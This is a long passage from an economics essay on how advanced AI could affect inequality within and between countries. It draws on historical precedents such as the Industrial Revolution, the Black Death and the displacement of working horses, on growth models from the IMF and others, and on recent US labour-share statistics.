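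Voluntary spending is a more promising check on inequality, because it passes money to other people, at least when the rich buy things that people make. Imas suggests that if the rich grow tired of what capital can produce, the return on capital will fall and they will spend more. But people who never tire of it would keep saving, and Trammell thinks they could end up with most of the wealth. He also expects owners to get better at protecting fortunes from their heirs, for example through trusts that release money slowly. Heavy taxes on capital or inheritance could limit inequality where spending does not, if governments managed to collect them.

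All of this assumes that people will still own the capital. A reader commenting on Trammell's essay argues that AI systems will more likely end up owning it, and that the human share will fall to roughly zero. During a rapid transition, new forms of capital would appear faster than any index could add them, and AI systems would know far more than human investors about which ones were valuable. Trammell assumes that rich and poor alike could buy good advice from AI, but investors who cannot judge the advice would have to trust the AI to act in their interest.

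Patel reaches a similar conclusion through a selection argument, in which firms and AI systems that reinvest everything outgrow those that pay their earnings out to people, regardless of anyone's intentions. Both arguments are speculative, since AI systems would need either legal rights to property or enough practical control to make human ownership a formality. But if either is right, being rich at the start of the transition would protect people less than Trammell's essay suggests, and even the heirs of today's largest shareholders could find their share of the total shrinking.

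## Rich and poor countries: divergence since 1820 and under advanced AI

Countries, like families, would enter an AI transition with very unequal amounts of capital. They were much closer together in 1820, when the Industrial Revolution was under way in Britain and beginning in France. Bourguignon and Morrisson (2002), in *Inequality Among World Citizens*, estimated how income was distributed across the world's population from 1820 to 1992. Over that period, income per person, adjusted for prices, rose about 7.5-fold. It rose a little more than threefold for the poorest fifth and almost tenfold for the richest tenth.

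Between 1820 and 1992, the poorest fifth's share of world income fell by half, from 4.7 to 2.2 percent, though their absolute income rose. The share of people in extreme poverty, living on roughly a dollar a day at 1985 prices, fell from 84 to 24 percent. Their number still grew, from about 890 million to 1.3 billion, because the world's population grew fivefold. If every income had risen at the average rate, only about 150 million people would have been extremely poor in 1992. The average income of the poorest two fifths fell only between 1929 and 1950, by about 2 percent, which is well within the margin of error.

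Most of the widening in incomes was between countries. Income per person in Britain was about three times China's in 1820, six times in 1910 and ten times in 1950. Between 1820 and 1950, income per person rose by about 17 percent in China, a little over 10 percent in India, and around 400 percent in the European countries that industrialised first. Historians call this the Great Divergence. By one measure that divides exactly into inequality between countries and inequality within them, differences between countries made up 12 percent of world inequality in 1820 and 60 percent in 1950.

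Chancel and Piketty (2021), in *Global Income Inequality, 1820-2020*, used newer data and carried the series forward to 2020.

| | 1820 | 1980 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest half's share of world income | 14% | 5% | 7% |
| Average income of richest tenth ÷ poorest half | 18 | 53 | 38 |
| China's income per person, as % of world average | 82% | 20% | 109% |
| India's income per person, as % of world average | 57% | 16% | 41% |

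China's average income fell by three quarters relative to the world average between 1820 and 1980. But the world average rose nearly sevenfold over the same period, on Bourguignon and Morrisson's figures, so average Chinese income still rose by roughly two thirds.

Inequality between countries peaked around 1980 and then fell, mainly because China and later India grew quickly. Parts of sub-Saharan Africa began to recover only after 2000, and others have yet to. Inequality within countries rose over the same decades, and according to the World Inequality Lab, which publishes these series, it is now larger than inequality between countries. The global Gini coefficient rose from 0.60 in 1820 to 0.72 in 1910, was 0.72 again in 2000, and fell to 0.67 by 2020, mostly after the 2008 financial crisis.

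The nineteenth-century figures involve a lot of guesswork because few countries have income records that old. Bourguignon and Morrisson estimate a Gini coefficient of 0.50 for 1820, well below Chancel and Piketty's 0.60, though both pairs find a large rise by 1910. Piketty (2025), in *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later*, sees a long movement towards equality since the late 1700s, counting legal status, education, gender and race as well as income. His own series with Chancel doesn't show this for global income, which was more unequally distributed in 2020 than in 1820.

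### Why catch-up growth could end

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, according to Trammell and Patel. This catch-up growth is possible because a rich country has to invent new technology to grow, while a poor one can import existing equipment and methods for its underused workers to use. Doing so is still hard in practice, because it also takes schools and working institutions.

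Cheap labour makes the imported equipment profitable. Suppose a poor country uses the same methods as a rich one but has an eighth as much capital per worker, and capital's share of income is one third in both. In the standard Cobb–Douglas model, output per worker in the poor country is half that in the rich one, and the return on a machine is four times as high. This gives investors a strong reason to send machines to the poor country, and its own savers a strong reason to build them.

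Under full automation, machines no longer need workers, so a machine produces the same income in any country. Income per person then depends almost entirely on capital per person. In the example, the poor country's income per person goes from half of the rich country's to an eighth. If both countries save the same fraction of their income, the ratio stays at an eighth.

So the gap in relative incomes would first widen and then stop changing. The poor country could still close it by saving more, but slowly. If machines return 20 percent a year and the rich country saves half of that while the poor one saves 60 percent, their economies grow by 10 and 12 percent a year, and catching up takes about 115 years. The poor country's own income would keep growing throughout, so its loss would only be relative. Foreign investors might also build robot factories there, since the factories could go anywhere.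 The profits would belong to the investors unless the government taxed them, but governments would be competing to attract the same factories.

Trammell and Patel take the point about catch-up growth from Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), whose *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* also describes a worse possibility. In their model, a country without capital sells labour-intensive goods, such as textiles, to buy food and other consumer goods. Automation abroad lowers the price of its exports. With one set of numbers in their formulas, an innovation raises capital's share of world income from 40 to 50 percent and world output by 7 percent, but the exporting country's absolute income falls by 11 percent. If capital were five times as plentiful, the same innovation would raise output by 26 percent and the country's income by 5 percent.

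A government can in principle tax the winners from automation to compensate the losers, but here the winners live in other countries. Wages can recover once investors have built more capital, but Korinek and Stiglitz show that this recovery can fail if land or raw materials are scarce enough. They also expect countries to fare differently. China, for example, has moved far enough beyond relying on cheap labour that it may be among the winners.

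### Natural resources and cheap AI

Countries with oil, minerals or sunshine own something that machines need. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states for the energy there, much more than for the local workforce. Trammell and Patel doubt that natural resources can help poor countries much. Even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, they would probably wait a long time before receiving much more than the roughly 5 percent of world income that these resources earn now. In fact, foreigners own many of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's.

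That is a good argument about relative shares, but 5 percent of a much larger total could be a lot of money for poor people. The poorest half of the world now receives about 7 percent of world income. If total income grew tenfold and these people had no other income, owning 14 percent of the world's natural resources would keep their income at today's absolute level. Owning all of the world's natural resources would give them about seven times their current income.

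The resources have to stay valuable, though. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that AI could help producers use less oil or metal, which could make a country that pays for its food with oil poorer in absolute terms. In 2021 they thought AI would, on balance, reduce demand for energy and materials. The rush to build data centres in the Gulf is evidence of the opposite, at least for energy. In their model, if machines replace workers completely and resources remain scarce, the owners of resources receive all the gains from growth in the long run.

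Poor countries might also benefit from AI simply by using it. A village that gets a good AI doctor for a few cents a visit is better off in absolute terms, even if its share of world income doesn't change. *The Next Great Divergence*, a December 2025 report from the United Nations Development Programme, counts 1.2 billion AI users, nearly 70 percent of them in developing countries. In some rich countries two thirds of people use AI, but in many low-income countries close to 5 percent do.

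Turning access to AI into growth is harder. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, stress a country's capacity to learn and adapt new methods, and are particularly concerned about economies below a certain threshold of human capital. They recommend using AI in ways that make learning and implementation easier, as well as widening access. Their concern applies mostly to AI that still needs skilled people to work with it. Fully automated machines would supply the skills themselves, and the shortage would then be of machines.

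Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have the same limitation. They could stop a poor country from falling further behind. If machines return 10 percent a year there and 20 percent at the frontier because the frontier has better software, copying that software could double the poor country's growth rate. But the two countries would then grow equally fast, so the gap in capital would remain. The poor country would also still need chips and electricity to run the models.

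### Estimates of a new divergence

The most detailed model of the question is in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, a 2020 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Alonso, Berg and colleagues. The model has a rich and a poor region that differ only in overall productivity, with income per person 15 times higher in the rich one. "Robots" stand for AI and related machines generally. They initially account for 4 percent of income in the rich region, and then their productivity doubles in both regions.

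Firms use more robots where wages are high, and the effect is strong when robots are good substitutes for workers:

ratio of robots per worker = (ratio of wages)^σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between robots and labour. If wages are 10 times higher in the rich region and σ is 3, its firms use 1,000 times as many robots per worker as firms in the poor region, so a doubling of robot productivity matters much more there. That doubling eventually raises output by 39 percent in the rich region and by less in the poor one, whereas both would gain equally if σ were 1. The rich region's gain falls to 23 percent when robots can replace only unskilled workers.

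The poor region also gains in the long run, so the income ratio in the 39 percent case rises from 15 but stays below 21. This increase is modest compared with the change between Britain and China after 1820, but doubling the productivity of machines that earn 4 percent of income is also far short of full automation.

The transition is harder on the poor region. Its savers send their money to the rich region, where robots are more profitable, so its own capital stock shrinks and its output falls in absolute terms for some years. Wages drop in both regions and take longer to recover in the poor one. Later the investments abroad pay off, and people in the poor region can consume more than they produce, though the workers whose wages fell may not be the people with savings abroad. Closing the border to capital would prevent most of the temporary loss, but also nearly all of the long-run gain.

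Alonso and colleagues find that the poor region suffers a permanent absolute loss in only one version of their model, where it specialises in goods that need a lot of unskilled labour and robots easily replace unskilled workers. The price of those goods falls, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, and the region's output can fall permanently. The price effect would reverse if robots replaced skilled workers instead. AI so far threatens well-paid office work more than earlier automation did, so cheap factory robots look more likely than chatbots to cause the permanent loss.

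Later IMF papers mostly agree on the direction. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) find that advanced economies adopt AI first and gain at once, while poorer ones adopt it late and initially suffer from a higher cost of capital. They expect the divergence to be temporary, though possibly long-lasting. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) finds that the gap in growth effects between advanced and low-income countries is likely to persist even if poorer countries become better prepared and get more access to data and technology. Poorer countries would still gain, but less than advanced economies, so they would lose in relative terms.

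UNDP's report is closer to a warning than a forecast. Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, told reporters that AI was "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries" after 50 years of convergence, according to Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025). The report's evidence is mainly about unequal starting points, such as differences in AI use. These make it plausible that poor countries will lose ground relative to rich ones, but UNDP also expects AI to raise growth and improve public services, and the report gives no particular reason to expect poor countries to become poorer than they are now.

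### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House also asks whether AI will bring a second Great Divergence, and describes what the administration is doing to secure American "AI dominance". Tom Davidson considers how far such dominance could go in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a Forethought essay he calls speculative.

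Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do all work, because output can then pay for more AI workers, who produce more output. (He notes that most economists do not expect much acceleration.) In his simple equation an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose two countries do not trade, and one starts with 8 times the output of the other. When the larger country's output has grown tenfold, the smaller's has grown by 13 percent, and the ratio between them is 71. When the larger's output has grown a hundredfold, it makes up 99.9 percent of their combined output. The smaller country's share has fallen, but its output is 14 percent higher than at the start.

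A large economy alone has not had this effect before. China had about 30 percent of world income in 1820, by Chancel and Piketty's figures, and then fell far behind. This doesn't refute Davidson, because his feedback loop requires advanced AI, but it does suggest that a lead in technology would matter more than a large economy.

Trade weakens the argument, since countries that trade freely grow as one bloc. The United States has about 25 percent of world output, and the countries that produce the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during its industrial revolution, and he estimates a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The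 United States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, either. Advanced chips depend on firms in many countries, and Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. He thinks a leading country might accept this if its economy would soon be doubling every year or faster. It might also cut its ties gradually, or use the threat of ending trade to get favourable terms. A sudden break would make other countries poorer in absolute terms, and the slower they grow, the longer the loss would last.

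Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. The Chinese developers of the model DeepSeek-R1 learned from American training techniques and improved on them. Anyone who can buy access to a model can train another on its answers, and buyers of robots can take them apart to see how they work. American AI companies would also want to sell to countries with factories and workers, such as Germany. If those companies competed hard, German firms might keep most of the gains, and the new robots would be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that make America richer. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying, such as an extension of today's export controls on chips.

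A commenter on the forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* disputes this, arguing that once AI systems do the research, no human employee will know the secrets, so there will be nobody to leak them or for foreign spies to recruit. That is plausible for research inside a data centre, but it doesn't protect the technology in robots already sold abroad. The argument also assumes that one country has a clear lead. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that Chinese organisations employ about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers and American ones 32 percent, although it regards the capital needed for AI as an American strength.

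Members of a winning bloc would have their own reason to hesitate, because some of them could be left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government to prevent a split.

Even a successful leader might not stay ahead. Once its technology reached physical limits, its growth would slow, and other countries could catch up by copying it. Davidson argues that the leader could keep its advantage by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output could use its temporary lead to claim 90 percent of the solar system's resources and keep that share permanently. The other countries would lose nothing they have today, and could become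 far richer on the remaining 10 percent, provided the leader left it to them.

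## How earlier economic transitions changed totals and shares

Many economists look to the agricultural and industrial revolutions for clues about who will gain from transformative AI. Both greatly increased total output, but ordinary people waited a long time for much of the benefit. Two other cases each show a single force almost in isolation. The Black Death made workers scarce, and tractors and motor vehicles replaced working horses.

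| Case | Total | Relative share | Absolute level | What ended the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early farmers | Rose enormously | Fell, after a long delay | Health probably worsened | Modern economic growth |
| English workers after the Black Death | Fell | Fell, then rose | Rose | Population growth |
| British workers, 1770–1860 | Rose | Fell or held steady (disputed) | Rose slowly | More capital and new kinds of job |
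| British handloom weavers | Rose | Rose, then collapsed | Rose, then collapsed | The trade almost disappeared |
| American working horses | Rose about fourfold | Fell to almost nothing | Demand collapsed | Nothing |

### Farming

People began to farm more than 10,000 years ago. An acre of crops feeds many more people than an acre of hunting ground, and the world's population grew from a few million to perhaps 200 million by the year 1. Total output must have grown by a similar factor, since all those people had to eat.

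Nobody recorded incomes when farming began, so archaeologists use the size of houses as a rough guide to wealth. Timothy Kohler and colleagues reported in Nature in 2017 that the Gini coefficient for house size averaged about 0.17 among hunter-gatherers, 0.27 among small-scale cultivators and 0.35 in larger farming societies. In a 2025 study of more than 47,000 dwellings, they found that lasting inequality usually appeared more than a thousand years after people first grew crops. It tended to appear when land, rather than labour, limited production. House size doesn't reflect wealth held as herds or jewellery, and a large house may just have held a large family, so these coefficients are not comparable with modern Gini coefficients for wealth.

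Skeletons provide evidence about absolute living standards. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to those predictions, early farmers were nearly 4 centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them. This suggests worse food or more disease in childhood, though the sample is small. Many other studies find more tooth decay and signs of illness in early farmers' bones. Some of these signs are ambiguous, because a person has to survive an illness long enough for it to mark the skeleton.

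If this reading is right, farming increased total resources but left the typical person with a smaller share and less in absolute terms, which is the combination people fear from AI. The usual explanation is that extra food led to more people, who competed for the same land. Machines that do human work could have a similar effect without population growth.

### The ceiling on inequality

A society in which everyone is barely surviving cannot be very unequal, because the poor have nothing for a ruler to take. Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, turned this observation into a formula. Suppose average income is *a* times subsistence, a small elite makes up a fraction ε of the population, and everyone else gets exactly enough to live on. The majority's share of income is then (1 − ε)/a. With two groups and no inequality inside either, the Gini coefficient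 is the elite's share of income minus its share of the population:

highest feasible Gini = 1 − (1 − ε)/a − ε = (1 − ε) × (a − 1)/a

When the elite is tiny, this is about (a − 1)/a. Milanovic and colleagues call the resulting curve the inequality possibility frontier.

| Average income ÷ subsistence | Highest feasible Gini |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

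They compared this ceiling with estimates of actual inequality in 28 pre-industrial societies. The extraction ratio is the actual Gini divided by the highest feasible one. Our World in Data's *How unequal were pre-industrial societies?* (2025) notes that many of these societies were close to the ceiling, while England and Holland moved away from it as they developed. *Inequality in Pre-Industrial Europe (1260–1850)* (Federico, Nuvolari and Vasta, 2021) describes a later version of the data in which India in 1750 and 1947 and Kenya in 1914 were at the ceiling. Early modern Europe was well below it, with an average Gini of 0.47.

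Growth lets an elite take a larger share while everyone else gains. Suppose average income rises from 2 to 4 times subsistence and the extraction ratio stays at 75 percent. The Gini rises from 0.375 to about 0.56. If the elite is tiny and everyone else is equal, the majority's share of income falls from 62.5 to 44 percent, but their average income rises from 1.25 to 1.75 times subsistence. If the extraction ratio were 100 percent throughout, the majority would gain nothing.

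This ceiling no longer constrains inequality much in rich countries. Average American income is very roughly 100 times bare subsistence, so a tenfold increase would raise the highest feasible Gini only from 0.99 to 0.999. The actual American Gini, 0.42, is less than half the maximum. Since rich countries already have plenty of income for an elite to take, whether AI makes their incomes extremely unequal depends on the forces that keep inequality so far below the ceiling.

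### The Black Death

Labour scarcity is the oldest of those forces, and its most famous example is the plague that reached England in 1348. The plague killed about a third of the population, according to the estimate that Federico and colleagues use. Output per person rose, but by less than the 50% needed to keep total output steady, so total output fell.

Each survivor of the plague had about 50 percent more land to work with. As with capital, if land and labour are hard to substitute for each other, more land per worker lowers landowners' share of income and raises workers'. But Federico and colleagues estimate that labour's share first fell, from about 52 percent before the plague to 42 percent in the quarter-century after it. The share began to rise in the 1370s, as the population continued to shrink, and then stayed above 60 percent until the end of the fifteenth century. Laws that capped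 wages and pushed workers into yearlong contracts may explain some of the delay.

Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, think daily wages overstate how much labourers gained after the plague, a period historians have called a golden age for labour. Earlier studies estimated annual income by multiplying a day's pay by 250 working days. Humphries and Weisdorf instead collected 6,800 payments to men hired by the year and added an estimate of the value of their board and lodging. After the plague, a day labourer could match a yearly worker's income by working two or three days a week. If day labourers worked only that much, their incomes rose a good deal less than their daily wages did.

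The population eventually recovered, and by 1600 labour's share had fallen to about 40 percent, according to Federico and colleagues. Humphries and Weisdorf put it at over 80 percent in the late 1500s. The gap shows how much any estimate of labour's share in this period depends on assumptions, especially about how many days people worked.

Labour's share of national income can also rise because people work more, even if wages do not. On Federico and colleagues' figures, the share rose again to about 63 percent by the 1660s, although wages barely changed, because more people were working and they were working more days.

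### Engels' pause

In 1845, Friedrich Engels described the misery of England's factory towns. Allen (2009) argues in *Engels' pause* that Engels' description was largely right about the preceding decades but wrong as a forecast. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 percent, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

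On Allen's figures, labour's share fell from almost 60 percent of income in the late 1700s to about half by the middle of the next century. Capital's share doubled from around 20 to over 40 percent, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10 to over 20 percent. Labour's share was back at its old level by 1900. Allen explains both the pause and its end with a single process:

1. From about 1800, new technology made workers more productive, which had the same effect as adding workers. There was now less capital per "effective" worker.
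2. Labour could not easily stand in for capital. Each new job in a growing town needed housing and infrastructure as well as tools, in fairly fixed amounts. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution at about 0.2, so scarce capital became very profitable and its share rose.
3. Capitalists saved about 20 percent of their profits, landlords about 14 percent of their rents, and workers almost nothing. Higher profits therefore raised investment, from 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s.
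4. By the middle of the century, capital was growing as fast as the effective workforce. From then on, wages rose with productivity.

Allen also ran the model with parts of the history removed, and the pause in wage growth appeared only with both faster productivity growth and population growth. Without faster productivity growth, the economy did not grow and inequality did not change. Without population growth, wages kept up with output fairly well, because Britain no longer had to equip so many extra workers.

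The ending matters most for AI because it depended on capital and labour being poor substitutes. In the constant-elasticity formula, if the elasticity of substitution is 0.2, a 10 percent rise in capital per effective worker cuts the ratio of capital income to labour income by about a third. If the elasticity is 2, the same rise increases that ratio by 5 percent. If machines replace workers, reinvested profits raise capital's share further instead of bringing it back down.

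### Which prices?

In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2022) accepts that living standards rose slowly but denies that labour's share fell much. He uses the same money wages as Allen, and their results differ mostly because he adjusts those wages using different prices.

Suppose a worker makes 100 yards of cloth a week, which sells for a penny a yard. The employer pays the worker 60 pence and keeps 40. Bread costs a penny a loaf. A better machine then doubles output to 200 yards, and competition halves the price of cloth. A week's cloth still sells for 100 pence, and the worker still gets 60.

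Labour's share has stayed at 60 percent. The wage has doubled from 60 to 120 yards of cloth, but it still buys 60 loaves of bread. Someone who compared the wage in bread with cloth output would see productivity double while wages stood still, and would wrongly conclude that labour's share had fallen to 30 percent. The gain went to people who buy cloth, some of them abroad, and not to the employer.

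Calculating labour's share means adjusting wages for the prices of what the country produces, whereas measuring workers' living standards means adjusting wages for the prices of what workers bought. Allen compared output with wages adjusted for consumer prices because a good yearly index of producer prices did not yet exist. In Britain, producer and consumer prices diverged as cotton cloth and other exports became cheaper. Between 1801 and 1840, the quantity of imports that a given quantity of British exports could buy fell by about 44 percent.

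The figures in the table come from Crafts's 2020 working paper. In the first three data columns, the 1770 values are set to 100. The last column is Crafts's summary of Allen's 2009 data.

| Year | Output per worker | Wage in consumer prices | Wage in producer prices | Labour share (Crafts) | Labour share (Allen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61% | 57% |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 | 56% | 56% |
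| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 | 59% | 48% |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 | 59% | 49% |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 | 60% | 44% |

Labour's share dipped in the late 1700s and then recovered, so if there was an Engels' pause, it came before the period Engels wrote about. Capital's share rose from 17 percent in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but almost all of that gain came out of landowners' share. Crafts describes this as a shift from the old rich to the new rich.

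Allen anticipated part of the objection. He also calculated labour's share from money values and found that it fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841, a fall of 5 points compared with about 7 in his main series. He concluded that changing prices did not fully explain the decline. But in later estimates based on tables of income by social class, Allen himself put the share at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846. Crafts also finds that the steady decline in Allen's main series conflicts with all the other estimates he compares. On balance, Crafts has the better case on labour's share. This also weakens Allen's explanation somewhat, because Allen inferred the low elasticity of 0.2 from the shares that Crafts disputes.

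The two historians differ less on workers' living standards. Even on Crafts's figures, wages adjusted for consumer prices rose by only 12 percent in the fifty years to 1820. He attributes this to slow productivity growth. Steam power, for example, added about 0.02 percentage points to annual productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and twenty times as much between 1850 and 1870. The population was also growing by over 1 percent a year, which in earlier centuries would have pushed wages down by about a quarter.

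ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) likewise argues that there was too little new output for either workers or owners to gain much. If Crafts and ITIF are right, the period is a poor precedent for AI, because automation was too slow to show whether rapid automation impoverishes workers or whether they recover from it.

### Longer hours and lost work

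The pause appears even milder in Humphries and Weisdorf's estimates of yearly incomes. In their series, real earnings rose by 35 percent between 1780 and 1840, close to the 38 percent rise in output per worker on the newer estimates. Labour's share dropped below 60 percent during early industrialisation, then recovered to 65 percent. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Humphries and Weisdorf's wage data, and Federico and colleagues find the pair's average labour share of about 70 percent implausibly high.

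Even if the yearly incomes are right, people worked more days to earn them. Humphries and Weisdorf calculate that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Someone who goes from 250 days to 300 at the same daily wage earns 20 percent more for 20 percent more work. It isn't clear how much of the extra work people chose to do, perhaps to buy new goods such as tea and sugar, and how much they had to do.

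Adjusting for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of city life also lowers the gain. After making these adjustments, the historian Charles Feinstein concludes that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s, according to an abstract reproduced by Equitable Growth.

Average earnings figures also leave out people who lost their work altogether, although their families were poorer as a result. Before the factories, spinning yarn by hand employed about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8 percent of the population, and nearly all of them were women. Machines then raised output per spinner more than a hundredfold. In an official survey from the 1830s, analyzed in Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, 34 percent of the 1,563 parishes that responded reported little or irregular work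 for women, and 14 percent reported none. The new textile factories employed less than 1 percent of the population in 1851, and over half of those workers were men and boys.

New occupations eventually made up for much of the lost work. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) says that from the second half of the nineteenth century technology created more new tasks for people, in jobs such as engineer and telephone operator, which drove up wages. The change had begun earlier. Crafts notes that lower-middle-class families grew from 9 to 15 percent of all families between 1798 and 1846. But *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) quotes an estimate that wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

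### The handloom weavers

Handloom weavers gained from mechanical spinning before the power loom ruined them. Spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it by hand. The number of weavers in the cotton industry rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. A weaver's weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830. By 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left.

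Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that hand-loom weavers' high pay helped to destroy their trade. The first commercially successful power loom averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, about half the speed of a good weaver. It was profitable only because weavers had become so expensive. If their pay had been no higher relative to building labourers' than in the 1770s, a power loom would have needed to make about 70 passes a minute to compete. Inventors would have had to spend far more before earning anything, and might have given up.

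Makers kept improving the power loom after it came into use, and its share of Britain's cotton cloth rose from 5 percent in about 1815 to 95 percent thirty years later. Power looms could not have caused all of the collapse in handloom weavers' pay, which began while the machines were still rare. The number of handloom weavers had grown more than sixfold in forty years, and this rush into a well-paid trade probably lowered wages too.

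Weavers' real wages fell to about a quarter of their peak and then kept falling, according to MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*. In 1806 weavers earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers, but by 1820 they earned 25 percent less. Many stayed in the trade because factory work was dangerous and strictly supervised, and because there were too few factory jobs for them until the 1820s. Their loss was both absolute and relative, even though the cotton industry was booming.

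### Working horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief warned that people might lose their place in production as horses had. Machines at first increased the demand for horses. Railways carried more goods and passengers, which horses took to and from the stations, and the number of American horses grew as the rail network expanded. The number of horses and mules peaked at around 26 million in the 1910s. By 1960 it had fallen to about 3 million, although the American economy had grown roughly fourfold.

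The economic historian Gregory Clark points out in *A Farewell to Alms* that there was always some wage at which owners would have kept their horses working, but that this wage fell below the cost of feed. Roughly a quarter of American farmland had grown feed for horses and mules, and it could now grow food for people. Restrepo's guarantee that AGI would not lower total wages fails in the same way if workers have to compete for land.

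The comparison fails in other respects:

- Horses owned nothing. A horse with shares in a tractor company could have lived on the dividends. People can own machines, although many own very little.
- Horses sold mainly muscle power, while displaced farm workers could move to factories and offices. This difference is important during partial automation, but full automation removes it by assumption.
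- Owners decided how many horses to breed, so fewer jobs soon meant fewer horses. People whose work loses its value still need an income.
- People are customers and may prefer to buy from other people. Even horses benefited a little from this kind of taste, since there are several million in the United States today, mostly for riding, racing and company.
- People can vote, strike and revolt.

What happened to horses is therefore a good guide to how demand for human labour could change, but not to how human incomes could change.

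### Would the old equalising forces still work?

Scarce labour, organisation, war and the vote have all raised workers' shares in the past. Full automation would weaken the first three.

Labour scarcity helped workers most after the Black Death, when nobody could build a machine to replace a ploughman who had died. By the nineteenth century, employers had started to respond to scarcity by buying machines. Power looms could weave linen in the 1840s, but manufacturers in northern Ireland still used hand weavers because wages were so low. Famine and emigration then reduced the workforce, wages rose in the 1850s, and the manufacturers bought power looms. If machines could do every job, employers would make up for any shortage of workers by adding machines.

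While some essential work still needs people, Allen's process could help workers. Britain invested only about a tenth of its output, which is one reason the process took decades. An economy that invested much more could have a shorter pause. The new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe could also help, but only if people could do them better or more cheaply than machines.

Organised workers get their power mainly from the output an employer loses when they strike. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative stresses that early factory workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and argues that new technology is unlikely to benefit workers who lack power. Under full automation, a legal right to strike would give workers little power, because production would continue without them. During a partial transition, the few people in jobs that machines cannot yet do might have more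 bargaining power than before, while everyone else might have less.

War reduced inequality in the twentieth century by destroying capital and leading governments to tax the rich heavily. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* that mass war, revolution, state collapse and plague have been the main causes of large falls in inequality. Mass war reduced inequality partly because governments needed millions of soldiers and had to offer them something in return. An army of machines would remove that need. Destroying capital would also have a shorter effect, since an economy whose capital doubled every year could lose half of it and recover within a year. The surviving fortunes might be even more concentrated than before.

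The right to vote doesn't depend on anyone's labour being scarce, but it had little to do with the end of Engels' pause. *The jobs apocalypse*, a May 2026 article in The Economist, observes that the Chartists, who campaigned for working men's right to vote, gained ground only once wages were already rising in the 1840s. Most working men in British towns could not vote until 1867, and those in the countryside could not until 1884. Voters had more influence later, through public schools, pensions and progressive taxes. Under full automation, voters could not make labour scarce again, so they would have to raise most people's incomes through taxes and transfers or by spreading the ownership of capital.

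## What income and wealth data show so far

Labour's share of US nonfarm business output fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the quarterly series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December. The share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8 percent in the second, according to Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*.

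A second widely reported figure is lower still, at 49.6%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) compares employees' pay and benefits with gross domestic income, the total of all incomes earned in the country. On that measure, workers look set to receive less than half of US income for 2026 as a whole, which has not happened in any other year since 1929.

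### Why the measures differ

The self-employed account for part of the difference. Employee compensation leaves out everything they earn, while the Bureau's measure adds an estimate of what their work is worth.

Business owners also have some choice about whether to take their income as salary or profit. Suppose an accountant earns 200,000 dollars a year from her own firm and takes 150,000 of it as salary. If a tax change leads her to take only 90,000 as salary and the rest as profit, measured labour income falls by 60,000 dollars, although she does the same work for the same total income.

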